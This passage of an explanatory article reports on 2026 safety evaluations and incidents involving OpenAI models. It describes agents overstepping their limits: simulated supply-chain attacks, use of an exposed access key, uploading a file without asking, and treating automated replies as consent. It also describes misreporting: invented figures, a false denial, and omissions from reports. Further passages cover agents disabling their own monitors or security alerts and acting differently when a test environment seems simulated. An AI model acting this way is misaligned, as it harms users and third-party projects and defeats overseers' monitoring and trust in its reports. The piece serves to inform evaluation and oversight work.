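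The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, were off. UK AISI's summary says Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports a lower figure from the institute's work, 60 of 499 runs (12%), and gives none for Sol. Socket criticises the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings.

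Astra went out of scope partly because the instructions were unclear. When UK AISI changed the exercise to rule out internet use more explicitly, the rate fell from 12% of runs to 0.4% (2 of 500). In a subset of runs likely to produce attacks, Astra considered the scope of the exercise every time and often went ahead anyway. It seems to respect explicit limits and interpret unclear ones in its own favour. Most of OpenAI's tests of restrictions start with an explicit refusal or warning, which is where Astra does well.

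That doesn't explain why Astra left the planted shortcut alone, even though no rule expressly forbade it. Astra may have learned to keep away from the systems that run a test, but not to be as cautious with strangers' projects. OpenAI says it didn't train on that exercise, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

The rate of completed attacks also depends on ability, because a model has to both attempt an attack and succeed at it. As an invented example, if Sol tried in 40% of runs and succeeded in 16% of those, while Astra tried in 35% and succeeded in 83%, their rates of completed attacks would be about 6% and 29%. A stronger model can therefore do more damage to the attacked project without being more inclined to overstep.

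The tests also treat questions to the user differently. In the workplace tests, a person or a stand-in can refuse when the agent stops to ask. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often tried to ask for permission (81%), but asking is not a safeguard if the agent treats an automatic reply as consent. Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

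Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. UK AISI doesn't know how much this suspicion influenced Astra, and notes that other companies' models have wrongly called real systems simulated before acting out of scope.

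In a July test with live internet access, UK AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs. Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. OpenAI explains that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. The institute had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, but meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits. The instructions left a similar gap in the later simulation.

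### After the launch

In mid-September OpenAI set up a framework for publishing "misalignment reports". IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists the first six cases, some of which began with ordinary questions. One model was asked for earnings figures for a California county. It used someone's exposed access key without authorisation, still didn't find the figures, and invented them. Another model was asked to list large lakes and found the right answer, but its instructions called for a web citation, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to cite, without asking the user. The lake case would have been hard to classify under OpenAI's Operator documents, because the answer was correct and the user may not have been harmed.

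On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to the Astra card. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or above on 50,319 tasks, 36% fewer than the 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same approximation, the true reduction could be from 6% to 57%. Flags for data exfiltration increased, and GPT-6 Sol was only modestly better than its predecessor at respecting warnings.

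Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The article gives no rates, so it isn't clear how much worse the model was than GPT-6 Astra, which also overstepped its instructions in some tests. The decision suggests that OpenAI was prepared to hold back a flagship model for exceeding its authorisation, and not only for dangerous capabilities.

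OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra for dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September to handle recurring work across email, Slack and other accounts. It tested whether dots stay within their limits as jobs accumulate. When a permission changed explicitly partway through a task, dots adapted in all 17 cases. In a harder test, the limits changed unannounced between tasks, and the agent had to work them out from records and context. With seven tasks in a row, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. With twelve, 19.7% did. That share rose 2.3 times while the number of tasks rose 1.7 times, so the risk per task seems to grow as the session gets longer. OpenAI saw no severe violations in this test.

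In October OpenAI reported that two agents had interfered with the company's monitoring during coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), someone had told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app. The agent took this as a reason to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra had never weakened security. Two incidents can't show that the measured rate was wrong, but the tests covered office software, whereas these agents were working on OpenAI's own code.

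In the GPT-6.1 Sol case, the model may have read an instruction too literally. The Astra case could be a copying error. The agent's false denial counts against that explanation, but the denial could also be an error if the agent hadn't noticed what it removed. OpenAI said it was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, and wrote, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

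Such cases may be harder to catch with November's GPT-6.2 models, which Infobae described as omitting information from their reports. If an agent gets round an access warning and doesn't mention it, its user has no reason to check what it did.
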